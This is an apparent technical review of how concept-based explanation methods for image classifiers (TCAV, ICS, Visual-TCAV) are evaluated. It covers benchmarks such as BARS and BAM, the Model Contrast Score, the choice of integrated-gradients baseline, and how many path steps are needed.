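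Schrouff and colleagues used BARS, a set of pictures of red and green, horizontal and vertical bars from *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019). A program draws the pictures, so researchers can redraw any of them in the other colour, changing nothing else, and run both versions through the network. The difference between the two outputs is the true effect of colour on that prediction. Schrouff and colleagues trained one network to recognise orientation and another to recognise colour, so each concept is essential to one network and irrelevant to the other.

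*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced BAM, a dataset whose images are closer to real photographs. Yang and Kim cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random places into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They left out scene images that already contained one of the objects. They made 1,000 pictures for each of the 100 combinations, so the object can't be used to predict the scene. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

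Yang and Kim checked that each network relied on the intended part of the image. When they removed the object, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. When they replaced the scene with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8%. The object network did not lose accuracy without the scene, nor did the scene network without the object. These checks show that dogs matter more to the object network than to the scene network, but not how much more, so the correct score for "dog" in either network remains unknown.

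### The Model Contrast Score

Since BAM fixes only relative importance, Yang and Kim compare a concept's scores in two networks. The Model Contrast Score (MCS) is the score in a network $F_1$ that needs the concept minus the score in a network $F_2$ that does not:

$$\text{MCS}_C = \text{score}_C(F_1)-\text{score}_C(F_2)$$

If "dog" scores 0.7 in the object network and 0.1 in the scene network, its MCS is 0.6. A method that always returns zero gets an MCS of zero, so it no longer passes the test.

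Schrouff and colleagues make the comparison stricter. For the network that needs the concept, they use the concept's score for the matching class, such as the concept "dog" for the class "dog". For the other network, they use the concept's highest score for any class. If "dog" scores 0.1 for nine scenes but 0.7 for cornfields, the MCS in the example falls to zero. Both teams use only correctly classified images, so the networks' mistakes do not count against the scoring method.

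A larger MCS is better for ICS, but not for the original TCAV score. The ideal MCS for TCAV is 0.5, because an essential concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. An MCS of 1 would mean that the irrelevant concept scored 0, as if it counted against the class. MCS therefore can't be used to rank TCAV against ICS, but it can show whether each method behaves as it should.

### The colour that the network ignores

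Schrouff and colleagues' orientation network hardly responds to colour. When they changed only the colour of the test bars, its output changed by 0.0011 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged absolute changes, so increases in some pictures could not cancel decreases in others, as they can in the signed average that Goyal and colleagues use.

The orientation network's layers still encode colour. Schrouff and colleagues measured how well each CAV separated new red pictures from new green ones, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random example of the concept a higher value than a random counterexample, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Colour reached 100% in all three layers. In the colour network, orientation reached only 59%, 54% and 51%. This is probably because a linear classifier can detect colour directly from the pixels,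 whereas detecting the orientation of a bar that could be anywhere takes more computation.

Schnoor and colleagues distinguish between whether a layer encodes a concept and whether the network uses that concept for its prediction. The orientation network encodes colour but does not use it for its prediction. TCAV should test whether a concept is used, but it gave colour significant scores in two of the three layers of this network. The direction was also inconsistent, since colour appeared to favour "vertical" in the first two layers and to count against it in the third.

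Schrouff and colleagues recomputed the MCS many times with resampled example pictures, for both concepts in all three layers. In five of the six cases, the middle 95% of the values ran from 0 to 1, because the irrelevant concept's TCAV score flips between 0 and 1 from one resample to the next.

In the sixth case, colour in the middle layer, the TCAV score was stable but wrong. The MCS was 0 in practically every resample, as it would be if colour scored 1 both in the network that needs it and in the one that ignores it.

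ICS was close to zero for the irrelevant concepts, and its median MCS was between 0.33 and 0.56 with a black-image baseline. The result for orientation in the colour network is less informative, because the CAV is little better than a random direction, which usually gets a small ICS. Colour in the orientation network is a better test, because the CAV separates the colours perfectly and ICS is still near zero.

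TCAV can be partly defended because Kim and colleagues recommended running it several times and averaging the results. If an irrelevant concept scores 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half, the average is 0.5, the correct score. Averaging can therefore fix the five cases where the score jumps, at least when the jumps are balanced, but it can't help with colour in the middle layer.

This may also explain why Yang and Kim judged TCAV much more favourably. They treated a higher MCS as better for every method, including TCAV, and TCAV had the highest MCS of the methods they compared on BAM, just ahead of Grad-CAM. They also discarded TCAV scores that failed a significance test and averaged the rest over layers, which would hide much of the jumping in the scores.

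Yang and Kim's other main result for TCAV is less decisive than it looks. They trained ten scene networks, the first on data with a dog in every picture of one scene class, the second with dogs in two classes, and so on up to all ten. The fewer the classes with dogs, the more a dog reveals about the scene. TCAV's MCS correlated better than any other method's with how much accuracy each network lost on bamboo forests when they removed the dog. But the networks with dogs in one to six classes lost between 14 and 21 percentage points, while the rest lost 2 points or less. A method could achieve a high correlation just by telling these two groups apart, without measuring the differences within each group.

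### When concepts occur together

In Schrouff and colleagues' pictures, colour was independent of orientation. Goyal and colleagues made red more common among horizontal bars and trained a new network on each version of the data. Zero in the middle column means that changing the colour did not change the output on average.

| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect of colour | TCAV score for colour |
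|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0 | 0 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 90% / 10% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The network trained on the 90/10 data ignored colour, and the one trained on the 99/1 data relied on it heavily, yet colour scored 1.0 in both. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class made the TCAV scores misleading. This may be because the CAV for colour also picks up orientation, just as a CAV for stripes can pick up brightness.

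The first row conflicts with Schrouff and colleagues' finding, because Goyal and colleagues report that TCAV correctly scored colour as unimportant when colours were balanced. They may have recorded scores that failed a significance test as zero, which would explain a score of zero on a scale where 0.5 marks irrelevance. The networks also came from separate training runs, and a score that varies between resamples could easily pass such a test in one study and fail it in another.

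ICS might make the same mistake with correlated concepts, since it depends on the same CAVs. In the last-layer example with a logit of 3, an irrelevant colour whose CAV is at 90° to the weight vector scores 0. If a correlation in the example pictures tilts the CAV to 60°, colour scores 0.113. Schrouff and colleagues used balanced data for both BARS and BAM, so their results do not show how ICS performs when concepts are correlated, though they list confounding among its limitations.

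### Shuffled labels and resampled pictures

A linear classifier will produce some direction for any two sets of pictures, so researchers need a way to reject meaningless CAVs. The original TCAV repeats the analysis with different random pictures and applies a t-test to the scores. Schrouff and colleagues noticed that the test in Kim and colleagues' paper compares the scores with 0.5, while the test in the published code compares them with the scores of CAVs trained on random pictures.

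Schrouff and colleagues instead test how well the CAV separates the pictures. They draw 100 resamples of the example pictures and train a CAV on each. For each resample, they also shuffle the labels "concept" and "not concept" ten times and train a CAV on each shuffled version. Shuffling removes any real connection between the pictures and the concept, so these CAVs can only do well by chance. The concept passes if fewer than 5% of them classify new pictures as well as the real CAVs do. An analyst who tests many concepts has to lower this threshold, because one in twenty meaningless concepts would otherwise pass by chance.

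This permutation test would reject a CAV that separates pictures no better than chance. The orientation CAV in the last layer of the colour network comes close to this. In the orientation network, colour is irrelevant, but its CAV separates pictures perfectly. The permutation test would not reject that CAV, because the test shows only that the layer encodes the concept.

A layer can also encode a concept that fails the test. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose a layer has two activations and places zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The layer distinguishes striped animals from plain ones, and a straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain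 ones. Both groups average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region of the layer's activation space instead of a direction.

Schrouff and colleagues also compute ICS with the shuffled CAVs, which gives a range of scores that arise by chance. If a concept's real scores overlap this range, the analyst has no evidence that the network uses the concept. This comparison does test whether the network uses the concept, but any error in the CAV also affects the result.

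Schrouff and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate sampling error and put an interval around the MCS. They run one set of pictures through both networks, then draw new sets of the same size from the recorded activations, with replacement, so some pictures repeat and others are left out. For each new set, they compute a CAV and a score on unseen pictures in each network, then take the difference between the two scores. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these differences.

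Such an interval covers only the variation due to which pictures were sampled. The networks, the layer, the baseline and the source of the pictures stay fixed, so the score may change a lot when any of them differs, even if the interval is narrow. For a score that jumps between 0 and 1, the shape of the distribution also matters, because an average MCS of 0.5 looks ideal even if no resample came near it.

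### From artificial pictures to photographs

Yang and Kim write that there is "no guarantee" a method that does well on BAM will be correct on real images. They argue that BAM is an easier test, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones too. That seems right, and it makes failures more informative than successes. TCAV's errors on BARS are a reason for caution, while ICS's success there is weaker evidence of reliability, because the networks were tiny and the pictures contained little besides a bar.

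BAM pairs every object with every scene equally often, but real zebras usually stand on grass. This lack of correlation is probably a more important difference from photographs than BAM's lack of realism. Goyal and colleagues tested correlated concepts on more realistic pictures by pasting an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They had found that networks tend to ignore the object when the scenes are easy to tell apart, so they chose two classes that are easy to confuse. TCAV again exaggerated weak effects. When 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers contained the object, its true effect on the output was 0.13 and its TCAV score was 0.72. At 99% and 1%, the true effect was 0.69 and the TCAV score was 1.00.

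With entirely natural photographs, researchers need another way to find a concept's true effect. Goyal and colleagues used an image-generating network to change the hair colour in photographs of celebrities, then measured how a gender classifier's output changed. For a classifier trained on a set in which 60% of women and 40% of men were blonde, they estimated the effect of blonde hair at 0.05, while its TCAV score was 0.76. This extends the BARS method to real faces, but if the generator also alters the make-up or the shape of the face, the measured effect includes those changes. De Santis and colleagues instead delete the concept from a layer's activations, which avoids editing pictures but relies on the same CAV as the score being tested.

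Without such a check, a disagreement between two scores is hard to settle. Schrouff and colleagues examined the class "basketball" in a network trained on ImageNet, using concepts for the players' perceived gender and skin tone. The TCAV scores were 0.85 and 0.91, which suggests that both concepts influence the prediction. The ICS scores were indistinguishable from those of shuffled CAVs, which suggests that neither does. The network correctly classified a few hand-picked photographs of players from under-represented groups, but Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove the network is unbiased.

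## How much does the baseline change the result?

The baseline can change the size of an ICS score more than tenfold. Schrouff and colleagues measured the same contrast between two networks as 0.75 with one baseline and 0.05 with another. When De Santis and colleagues changed the baseline of Visual-TCAV, its scores moved by less than 0.05 on average. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the groups tried different baselines and Visual-TCAV's rescaling hides part of the effect.

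### The baselines researchers have tried

Each baseline stands for a picture with something missing, but researchers disagree about what should be missing.

| Baseline | How the analyst makes it | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white image | Give every pixel its lowest or highest value, then run the image as far as the chosen layer | ICS |
| Noise image | Draw random pixel values, then run the image | ICS |
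| Average image | Average the pixels of many pictures, then run the result | ICS |
| Average activation | Run many pictures, then average their activations | ICS, Visual-TCAV |
| Zero activation | Set every number in the layer to zero | Visual-TCAV |
| Random activation | Add noise to the layer's average activation | Visual-TCAV |
| Entropy-maximising point | Find the nearest activation at which the network is undecided | ICS |
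| Concept-removing activation | Subtract some of the CAV from the picture's own activation | ICS |

A black image and a zero activation are usually different baselines, because a black image rarely produces all zeros in the layer being explained. Most layers add a constant, called a bias, so their output can be nonzero even when every pixel is zero. If a channel in the first layer has a bias of 0.5, its feature map for an all-zero image is 0.5 everywhere, and later layers take those values as input. Many networks also shift the pixel values before the first layer, so a black pixel may not enter the network as a zero.

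The baseline matters because IG multiplies each average gradient by the activation's distance from the baseline. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 on a zebra's flank. If the baseline is zero activation, the distance is 1 and the channel can receive a nonzero attribution. If the baseline is the activation for a black image, and that is also 1, the distance and the attribution are both zero.

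A zero baseline is easier to justify in an inner layer than a black baseline is in an image. After a ReLU, a zero usually means that the channel hasn't detected its pattern, whereas black pixels can be part of the object, as in a zebra's stripes. But a missing pattern can also be evidence. De Santis and colleagues' small network recognised zebras by the absence of two letter tags. If the channels for those tags are at zero on an untagged zebra, a zero baseline gives them no credit. A baseline of average activations could give them credit, because the channels would be below it.

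A zero activation may also be a state that no photograph produces. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the straight path from a zero baseline can start outside the range of the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. IG includes those gradients in its sum. A completeness check can't detect the problem, since the attributions still add up to the change in output.

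### Black and white are not neutral

Schrouff and colleagues checked what their bar-orientation network predicts at each baseline. If "no information" means an undecided network, the probability of "vertical" should be 50%. The last two columns of this table give the total that the attributions must add up to, by completeness, if the network is certain about the bar in the picture.

| Baseline | Probability of "vertical" | Total for a vertical bar | Total for a horizontal bar |
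|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-maximising | 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Black image | 62% | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| Average image | 66% | +0.34 | −0.66 |
| Average activation, first layer | 1% | +0.99 | −0.01 |
| White image | 100% | 0 | −1.00 |

The network classifies a plain white image as a vertical bar with 100% probability. If white is the baseline and the input is a real vertical bar, the probability is 100% at both ends of the path, so the attributions of all the axes sum to zero. ICS measures the attribution of a single axis, so it can still be nonzero.

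Noise is a worse baseline than its average of 60% suggests. The network classifies some noise images as vertical and others as horizontal, both with high confidence, so the standard deviation is 41 percentage points. Schrouff and colleagues report 66% for the average image, which is further from neutral than the figure for black, although they describe the average image as a tie.

Surprisingly, the network classifies the average activation of ordinary pictures as a horizontal bar with 99% confidence. Because the layers are nonlinear, averaging the activations of many pictures is not the same as running the average picture through the network, and the result need not resemble any of the pictures.

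The MCS is a concept's score in a network that needs it minus its score in one that ignores it, and it depends less on the baseline here. Schrouff and colleagues call it relatively consistent, and it is clearly positive for both concepts in all three layers with either baseline, a black image or the entropy-maximising point. But changing the baseline reverses the ranking of the layers for both concepts. From the first layer to the last, the MCS for colour is 0.41, 0.45 and 0.56 with black, and 0.47, 0.36 and 0.34 with the entropy-maximising point. For orientation, it is 0.36, 0.33 and 0.42 with black, and 0.46, 0.47 and 0.35 with the entropy-maximising point. Some of the intervals overlap, so part of this may be chance. Still, an analyst looking for the layer with the highest MCS would choose the last one with black and an earlier one with the entropy-maximising point.

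### How much of the concept to remove

A concept-removing baseline subtracts $\lambda$ units of the CAV from the picture's activation, and ICS becomes the resulting drop in probability. The analyst no longer needs to find a neutral picture but has to choose $\lambda$.

Suppose a photograph has a zebra logit of 3 in a two-class network, and each unit of "stripes" removed lowers the logit by 1.5. The score is

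$$\text{ICS}=\sigma(3)-\sigma(3-1.5\lambda)$$

The table compares stripes with a weaker concept, "grass", whose removal lowers the logit by 0.5 per unit.

| $\lambda$ | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.905 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.833 |
| 20 | 0.953 | 0.952 |

The score for stripes more than triples between $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=2$, and doubles again by $\lambda=4$. It can't exceed 0.953, the network's starting probability. The score for grass also reaches this limit, but at a larger $\lambda$. At $\lambda=2$ stripes look six times as important as grass, but at $\lambda=20$ the two are practically equal. Schrouff and colleagues warn more generally that a small $\lambda$ makes every score small and a large one can make every direction look relevant. They leave the choice of $\lambda$ to future work.

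The effect of the subtraction also depends on the layer. The CAV has length 1, so subtracting 100 units may be a modest change in a layer with large activations but an unreasonably large one in a layer with small activations. Schrouff and colleagues used $\lambda=100$ in all four ResNet50 layers they tested on BAM, so differences between those layers could partly reflect how large the subtraction was relative to each layer's activations.

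They also describe a version without a free $\lambda$, the concept-occluding baseline. It moves the activation along the CAV until it reaches the CAV classifier's boundary between concept pictures and the others. A picture 2 units on the striped side of the boundary loses 2 units of stripe, and a picture 3 units on the other side gains 3. The amount therefore depends on both the picture and where the boundary happened to fall when the classifier was trained.

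Neither version necessarily corresponds to a photograph without stripes. Schrouff and colleagues moved the activation twice as far, to its mirror image on the other side of the boundary, and found an input that produced this activation but looked identical to the original picture. The network's prediction did not change either. Subtracting a CAV can therefore change a linear classifier's output at that layer without removing anything a person would recognise as the concept.

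### Three baselines on more realistic pictures

BAM, with its objects pasted into scenes, gives the largest differences. These are Schrouff and colleagues' median MCS values for the last layer of ResNet50:

| Concept | Concept-removing, $\lambda=100$ | Black image | Entropy-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
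| Bedroom | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bowling alley | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

All eighteen values and their 95% intervals are positive, so with every baseline, each concept scores higher in the network that needs it. The size and ranking of the values are less consistent across baselines. The value for "backpack" is fifteen times as large in the first column as in the last. "Bamboo forest" has the highest MCS with two of the baselines and the lowest with the third, and its interval doesn't overlap with that of "bird" in either the first or the last column.

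The geometry of the path probably explains much of the gap. With the concept-removing baseline, the path follows the CAV for all 100 units. The path from the entropy-maximising point follows the direction that changes the prediction fastest, and ICS counts only the component along the CAV. In the last layer of a two-class network, this restriction multiplies the score by the squared cosine of the angle between the CAV and the weight vector.

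For a logit of 3, a weight vector of length 1 and a CAV at 75° to it, ICS is 0.030 with the entropy-maximising point as the baseline. With $\lambda=100$, the subtraction lowers the logit by about 26 and ICS is 0.953. Even at 89°, where the concept is almost irrelevant, ICS is 0.174 with $\lambda=100$, compared with 0.0001 at the entropy-maximising point. The same CAV can therefore look decisive or negligible depending on the baseline, though these numbers don't transfer exactly to BAM, which has ten classes.

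The MCS on BAM was 0.73 or higher in the last layer, so $\lambda=100$ did not make every direction look relevant there. If it had, the irrelevant concepts would also have scored highly and the MCS would have been close to zero. But BAM establishes only which network should score higher, so these values don't show that 0.75 is a better measure of how much backpacks matter than 0.18.

One block of layers earlier, the MCS for "backpack" is 0.61 with the concept-removing baseline, 0.08 with black and 0.00 with the entropy-maximising point. An analyst who had used only the entropy-maximising point might have concluded that the layer has nothing to do with backpacks. The baseline also affects which remedies seem to work. When Schrouff and colleagues added altered copies of the example pictures to improve the CAVs, the MCS rose in most layers with the concept-removing baseline but only marginally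 with black.

They report less detail for ordinary photographs. On ImageNet they mostly used a white image as the baseline, and say that black gave consistent results. That is reassuring for those two baselines, but they give no figures for the comparison and mostly judge the scores by whether they look sensible, for instance whether stripes matter for classifying zebras.

### Three baselines for Visual-TCAV

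De Santis and colleagues ran a larger comparison, on five concept-class pairs in three networks. They computed concept attributions from an all-zero activation, and then again from two alternatives. The first was the average feature maps of a pool of random images. The second was Gaussian noise centred on that average, with a spread matched to the layer and no negative values where the layer can't produce them. The figures are average differences from the scores with the zero baseline, and average rank correlations with them:

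| Network | Error, average activation | Error, random activation | Rank correlation, average | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.980 | 0.969 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| VGG16 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.987 | 0.977 |

The errors grow with depth, from 0.005 in the earliest of the seven layers to 0.027 in the deepest for the average activation, and from 0.008 to 0.047 for random noise. The mean rank correlation stays above 0.96 at every depth, so the images that score highest with one baseline nearly always score highest with the others.

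De Santis and colleagues attribute the growing errors to larger scores in deeper layers. This is plausible, but they don't report the average scores alongside the errors, so the relative change is unknown. An error of 0.047 is 8% of a score of 0.60 but almost half of a score of 0.10. All five concepts, such as "waffled" for waffle irons and "chequered" for crossword puzzles, are close to being part of the definition of their class, so the test doesn't show what happens to a concept with a weak influence, where a shift of this size could matter most.

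The errors also vary around their averages. For random noise in the deepest layer, the standard deviation is 0.040, nearly as large as the average error. In ResNet50V2, noise stays closer to the zero baseline than the average activation does, even though the noise is centred on that average. De Santis and colleagues don't explain this.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of Visual-TCAV's steadiness comes from its rescaling. The method divides every class's gain in logit by the largest gain, so the total for the class with the largest gain is always 1, whatever the baseline. The concept map and the channel weights don't use IG, so they don't depend on the baseline. The baseline can therefore change the score only by changing how the attributions are distributed among channels and locations. This is an inference from the formula, and neither group tested it.

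In the invented zebra layer from earlier, the positive attributions added up to 12 and stripes scored 0.60. If a new baseline halves every attribution, stripes still score 0.60, because the method divides by the total, which also halves. Without this rescaling, the score would halve. If the new baseline instead lowers only the largest attribution, from 6 to 4, the distribution of attributions changes and the score falls to 0.52.

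This protection can fail because the class with the largest logit doesn't always have the largest gain. Suppose a photograph has logits of 10 for zebra and 8 for horse. If both logits are 0 at the baseline, zebra has the larger gain and its total is 1. If the baseline logits are 4 for zebra and 1 for horse, the gains are 6 and 7, so zebra's total falls to 0.86 and every concept's score for zebra shrinks with it. A baseline that resembles the target class could therefore change the result more than the three baselines tested.

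ICS has no such rescaling. It also uses probabilities, so if the network already classifies the baseline confidently, there is little change left to attribute, as happened with the white image for vertical bars.

The choice of baselines matters too. De Santis and colleagues compared three generic activations that don't depend on the picture or the concept. But the largest gap in Schrouff and colleagues' results is between a baseline built from the CAV and one built from the network's decision boundary. Schrouff and colleagues also used a black image and a white image, which are generic too, and these gave similar results on ImageNet. The choice of baselines can't be the whole explanation, though, because results from the entropy-maximising point and the black image still differ by a factor of three or more for most of the BAM concepts.

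The studies also report different quantities. An MCS that falls from 0.18 to 0.05 loses most of its value, but the absolute difference of 0.13 is less than three times the largest average error in the Visual-TCAV test. The MCS difference is between two networks, while the Visual-TCAV error is an average change within a single network, for concepts that the analyst already expects to matter. Repeating the Visual-TCAV test without rescaling, or computing ICS from De Santis and colleagues' three activations, would show how much each difference contributes.

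### Choosing a baseline, or averaging over many

Researchers had the same dispute earlier about pixel attributions. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* why a fixed value represents missing information poorly. In a network that predicts health risks, for example, a blood sugar level of zero means a fatal condition rather than a missing measurement. With a baseline of zero, a patient with that level would get no attribution for it, just as a black pixel gets none when the baseline is a black image.

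Several other baselines can replace the black image, but each has its own flaw. The image furthest from the original in pixel values differs from it at every pixel, but contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy seems a natural way to represent missing detail, but it gives more attribution to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise can match some of the original's pixels by chance, and those pixels then get almost no attribution.

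Averaging over many baselines reduces these accidents. The method, called expected gradients, draws baselines $x'$ from a distribution $D$, often the training pictures, and averages their attributions:

$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[\text{IG}_i(x,x')\big]$$

For the network that recognises vertical bars, half the baselines would be vertical bars and half horizontal. A vertical bar would then have a total of 0 with the vertical baselines and 1 with the horizontal ones, or 0.5 on average. The entropy-maximising point gives the same total, but using it requires the analyst to find a point where the network is undecided. Averaging only the black and white baselines would give a vertical bar a total of 0.19. Schrouff and colleagues suggest trying averaged baselines with ICS but don't test them.

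The analyst still has to choose the distribution. Sturmfels and colleagues also found that the averaged attributions need more samples to converge. *FRInGe* (2026) describes related approaches that build sets of baselines or weight several candidates. These also make the result depend less on any one reference, but still require a choice of baselines.

One common benchmark for comparing baselines deletes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. The test has to replace those pixels with something, so it needs its own definition of "missing". Sturmfels and colleagues ran such tests on 1,000 images and found that the blurred baseline did especially well when they deleted pixels by blurring them. They did not name a best baseline.

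The choice of baseline sometimes hardly matters. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), which applies IG to text, compared several baselines, found only a weak effect on performance, and chose zero. This is closer to De Santis and colleagues' result than to Schrouff and colleagues', and it suggests that sensitivity to the baseline has to be measured for each network and task.

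Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that the best baseline is the nearest point on the network's decision boundary that also lies within the range of the data. This is close to the entropy-maximising point, except that the baseline should also resemble the training data. They choose the nearest point because a path from a distant one may cross the boundary several times, so that IG mixes gradients from unrelated parts of the boundary.

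Morasso and colleagues tested the baselines on synthetic data, including simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features carried information. Their recommended baseline gave only positive attributions, while a random one gave a mixture of signs. They count this as a success, but it is weak evidence that the attributions are right. In a linear classifier, using the nearest point on the decision boundary as the baseline makes each attribution proportional to the square of that feature's weight, so none can be negative for the predicted class. They acknowledge that this loses information and advise analysts to examine the gradients and distances separately.

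*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats dependence on the baseline as potentially useful, because an explicit baseline makes the analyst's question clear. Its test case is the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model whose states move around two lobes. With the average state as the baseline, every variable has little importance near the centre, where states are close to the baseline. This result is reasonable if the analyst wants to know why a state differs from the average, but it is a poor guide to what the model depends on there.

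### What no baseline can provide

Some questions cannot be answered using IG, whichever of the usual baselines is chosen. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that, like IG, are complete and linear. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

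Suppose two functions take a single input, which is 0 at the baseline and 2 in the picture. Function A rises steadily from 0 to 1 over this range. Function B rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. IG gives the input an attribution of 1 in both cases, because completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in output. But a small increase in the input from 2 raises A and lowers B, so an analyst can't use the attribution to predict the direction of the change.

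Their theorem extends this to any attribution value and any two kinds of behaviour near the picture. Suppose an analyst uses the attribution to decide between the two. The test's sensitivity is its worst-case chance of recognising the second kind of behaviour, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of recognising the first. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Guessing without looking at the network achieves exactly 1. The proof requires networks whose behaviour can vary freely away from the picture, and a baseline outside the neighbourhood in question. A black image normally satisfies the second condition. Moving the baseline very close to the picture would avoid the theorem, but IG would then be little more than the gradient times a short distance, and saturation would return.

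The theorem is about the worst case, so networks trained on real data could behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output responded to the feature at all. A baseline of all zeros generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum, but both were often close to guessing. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were near guessing. The image features were single pixels, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well concept scores would do.

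The argument also applies to ICS, because ICS is IG's attribution for one axis of a rotated layer. If ICS is 0.3 with a black image as the baseline, we still can't tell whether slightly more stripe would raise the zebra probability. The theorem's implications for Visual-TCAV are less clear, because Visual-TCAV discards the negative attributions and rescales the rest, so its final scores are no longer complete.

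Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network many times to answer it. For ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time. Testing a concept should take far fewer runs, because a concept is a single direction. The concept-removing baseline already works this way and requires two runs of the later layers for each value of $\lambda$. An analyst could plot the drop in probability over a range of values instead of defending one. The scores of 0.135, 0.453 and 0.905 for stripes would be three points on that curve, although the curve would still depend on the CAV.

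## How many path steps are enough?

The number of path steps determines how accurately IG computes the integral set by the baseline. In Visual-TCAV, 20 steps give almost the same scores as 300. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) needed 128 steps to bring the total of its pixel attributions within 7% of the correct value on InceptionV3, one of the networks in the Visual-TCAV test. These results disagree less than they appear to, because the two tests follow different paths and measure different errors.

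### The trapezoidal rule

Plot the gradient against the position on the path, and IG needs the area under the curve. The sum that Sundararajan and colleagues use treats the gradient as constant across each interval, equal to its value at the far end. De Santis and colleagues use the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring values with straight lines. If $g(t)$ is the gradient at fraction $t$ of the path, then with $n$ equal intervals

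$$\int_0^1 g(t)\,dt\approx\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{g(0)}{2}+g\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\right)+\dots+g\left(\tfrac{n-1}{n}\right)+\frac{g(1)}{2}\right]$$

This takes $n+1$ gradients, since both ends count.

The rule is less accurate when the output bends sharply. Suppose the probability of zebra along the path is the sigmoid $\sigma(20t-10)$. It stays near 0, climbs from 0.12 to 0.88 between $t=0.4$ and $t=0.6$, and then levels off near 1. Its gradient has a narrow peak of 5 at $t=0.5$ and is almost zero at both ends. The true change in output over the whole path is 0.9999.

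| Intervals | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.002 |

With two intervals, the middle point lands on the peak, and the estimate is the area of a triangle 5 high and 1 wide. With three, the points fall on either side of the peak and mostly miss it. The estimate settles only when the points are close enough together to trace the peak's shape. *Computing Integrals Involved the Gaussian Function with a Small Standard Deviation* (2018) describes the same failure for bell-shaped peaks, where the rule needs more points to start converging as the peak gets sharper.

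The logit in this example is $20t-10$, a straight line with a gradient of 20 everywhere. One interval gives its change exactly.

In a network built from ReLUs, the gradient of a logit is a staircase. It stays constant until some ReLU switches on or off, then jumps. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, use this to compute IG without approximation: they find every jump on the path and take one gradient between each pair of neighbours. On three small image classifiers this took about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 gradients per image on average. With the exact answer in hand, they could count how many evenly spaced points each approximate rule needed to stay within 5% of it. The trapezoidal rule needed 92, 92 and 223, while a sum using the near end of each interval needed 137, 150 and 269. (These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000.)

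They recommend the trapezoidal rule, but in every network some images did worse with it. The toy function $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ shows how this can happen. With a baseline of 0 and an input of either 2 or 2.49, the true attribution is 1. Using five intervals, the trapezoidal rule gives exactly 1 for an input of 2, while the far-end sum gave 0.8 earlier. For an input of 2.49, the trapezoidal rule gives 1.245 and the far-end sum gives 0.996. The errors change because moving the input changes where the function's bend falls between two sample points.

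### What happens to Visual-TCAV with fewer steps

De Santis and colleagues normally use 300 steps. They recomputed their scores with fewer steps on the same images, concepts and layers as their baseline test. The table gives the mean absolute difference from the 300-step score and the running time per concept-class pair in minutes and seconds.

| Steps | InceptionV3 | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
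| 20 | 0.0002 (3:27) | 0.0003 (2:16) | 0.0019 (2:28) |
| 50 | 0.0001 (5:10) | 0.0001 (2:41) | 0.0006 (3:32) |
| 100 | 0.0000 (10:52) | 0.0000 (3:16) | 0.0003 (5:13) |
| 200 | 0.0000 (16:25) | 0.0000 (4:21) | 0.0001 (8:18) |
| 300 | reference (23:43) | reference (6:32) | reference (16:04) |

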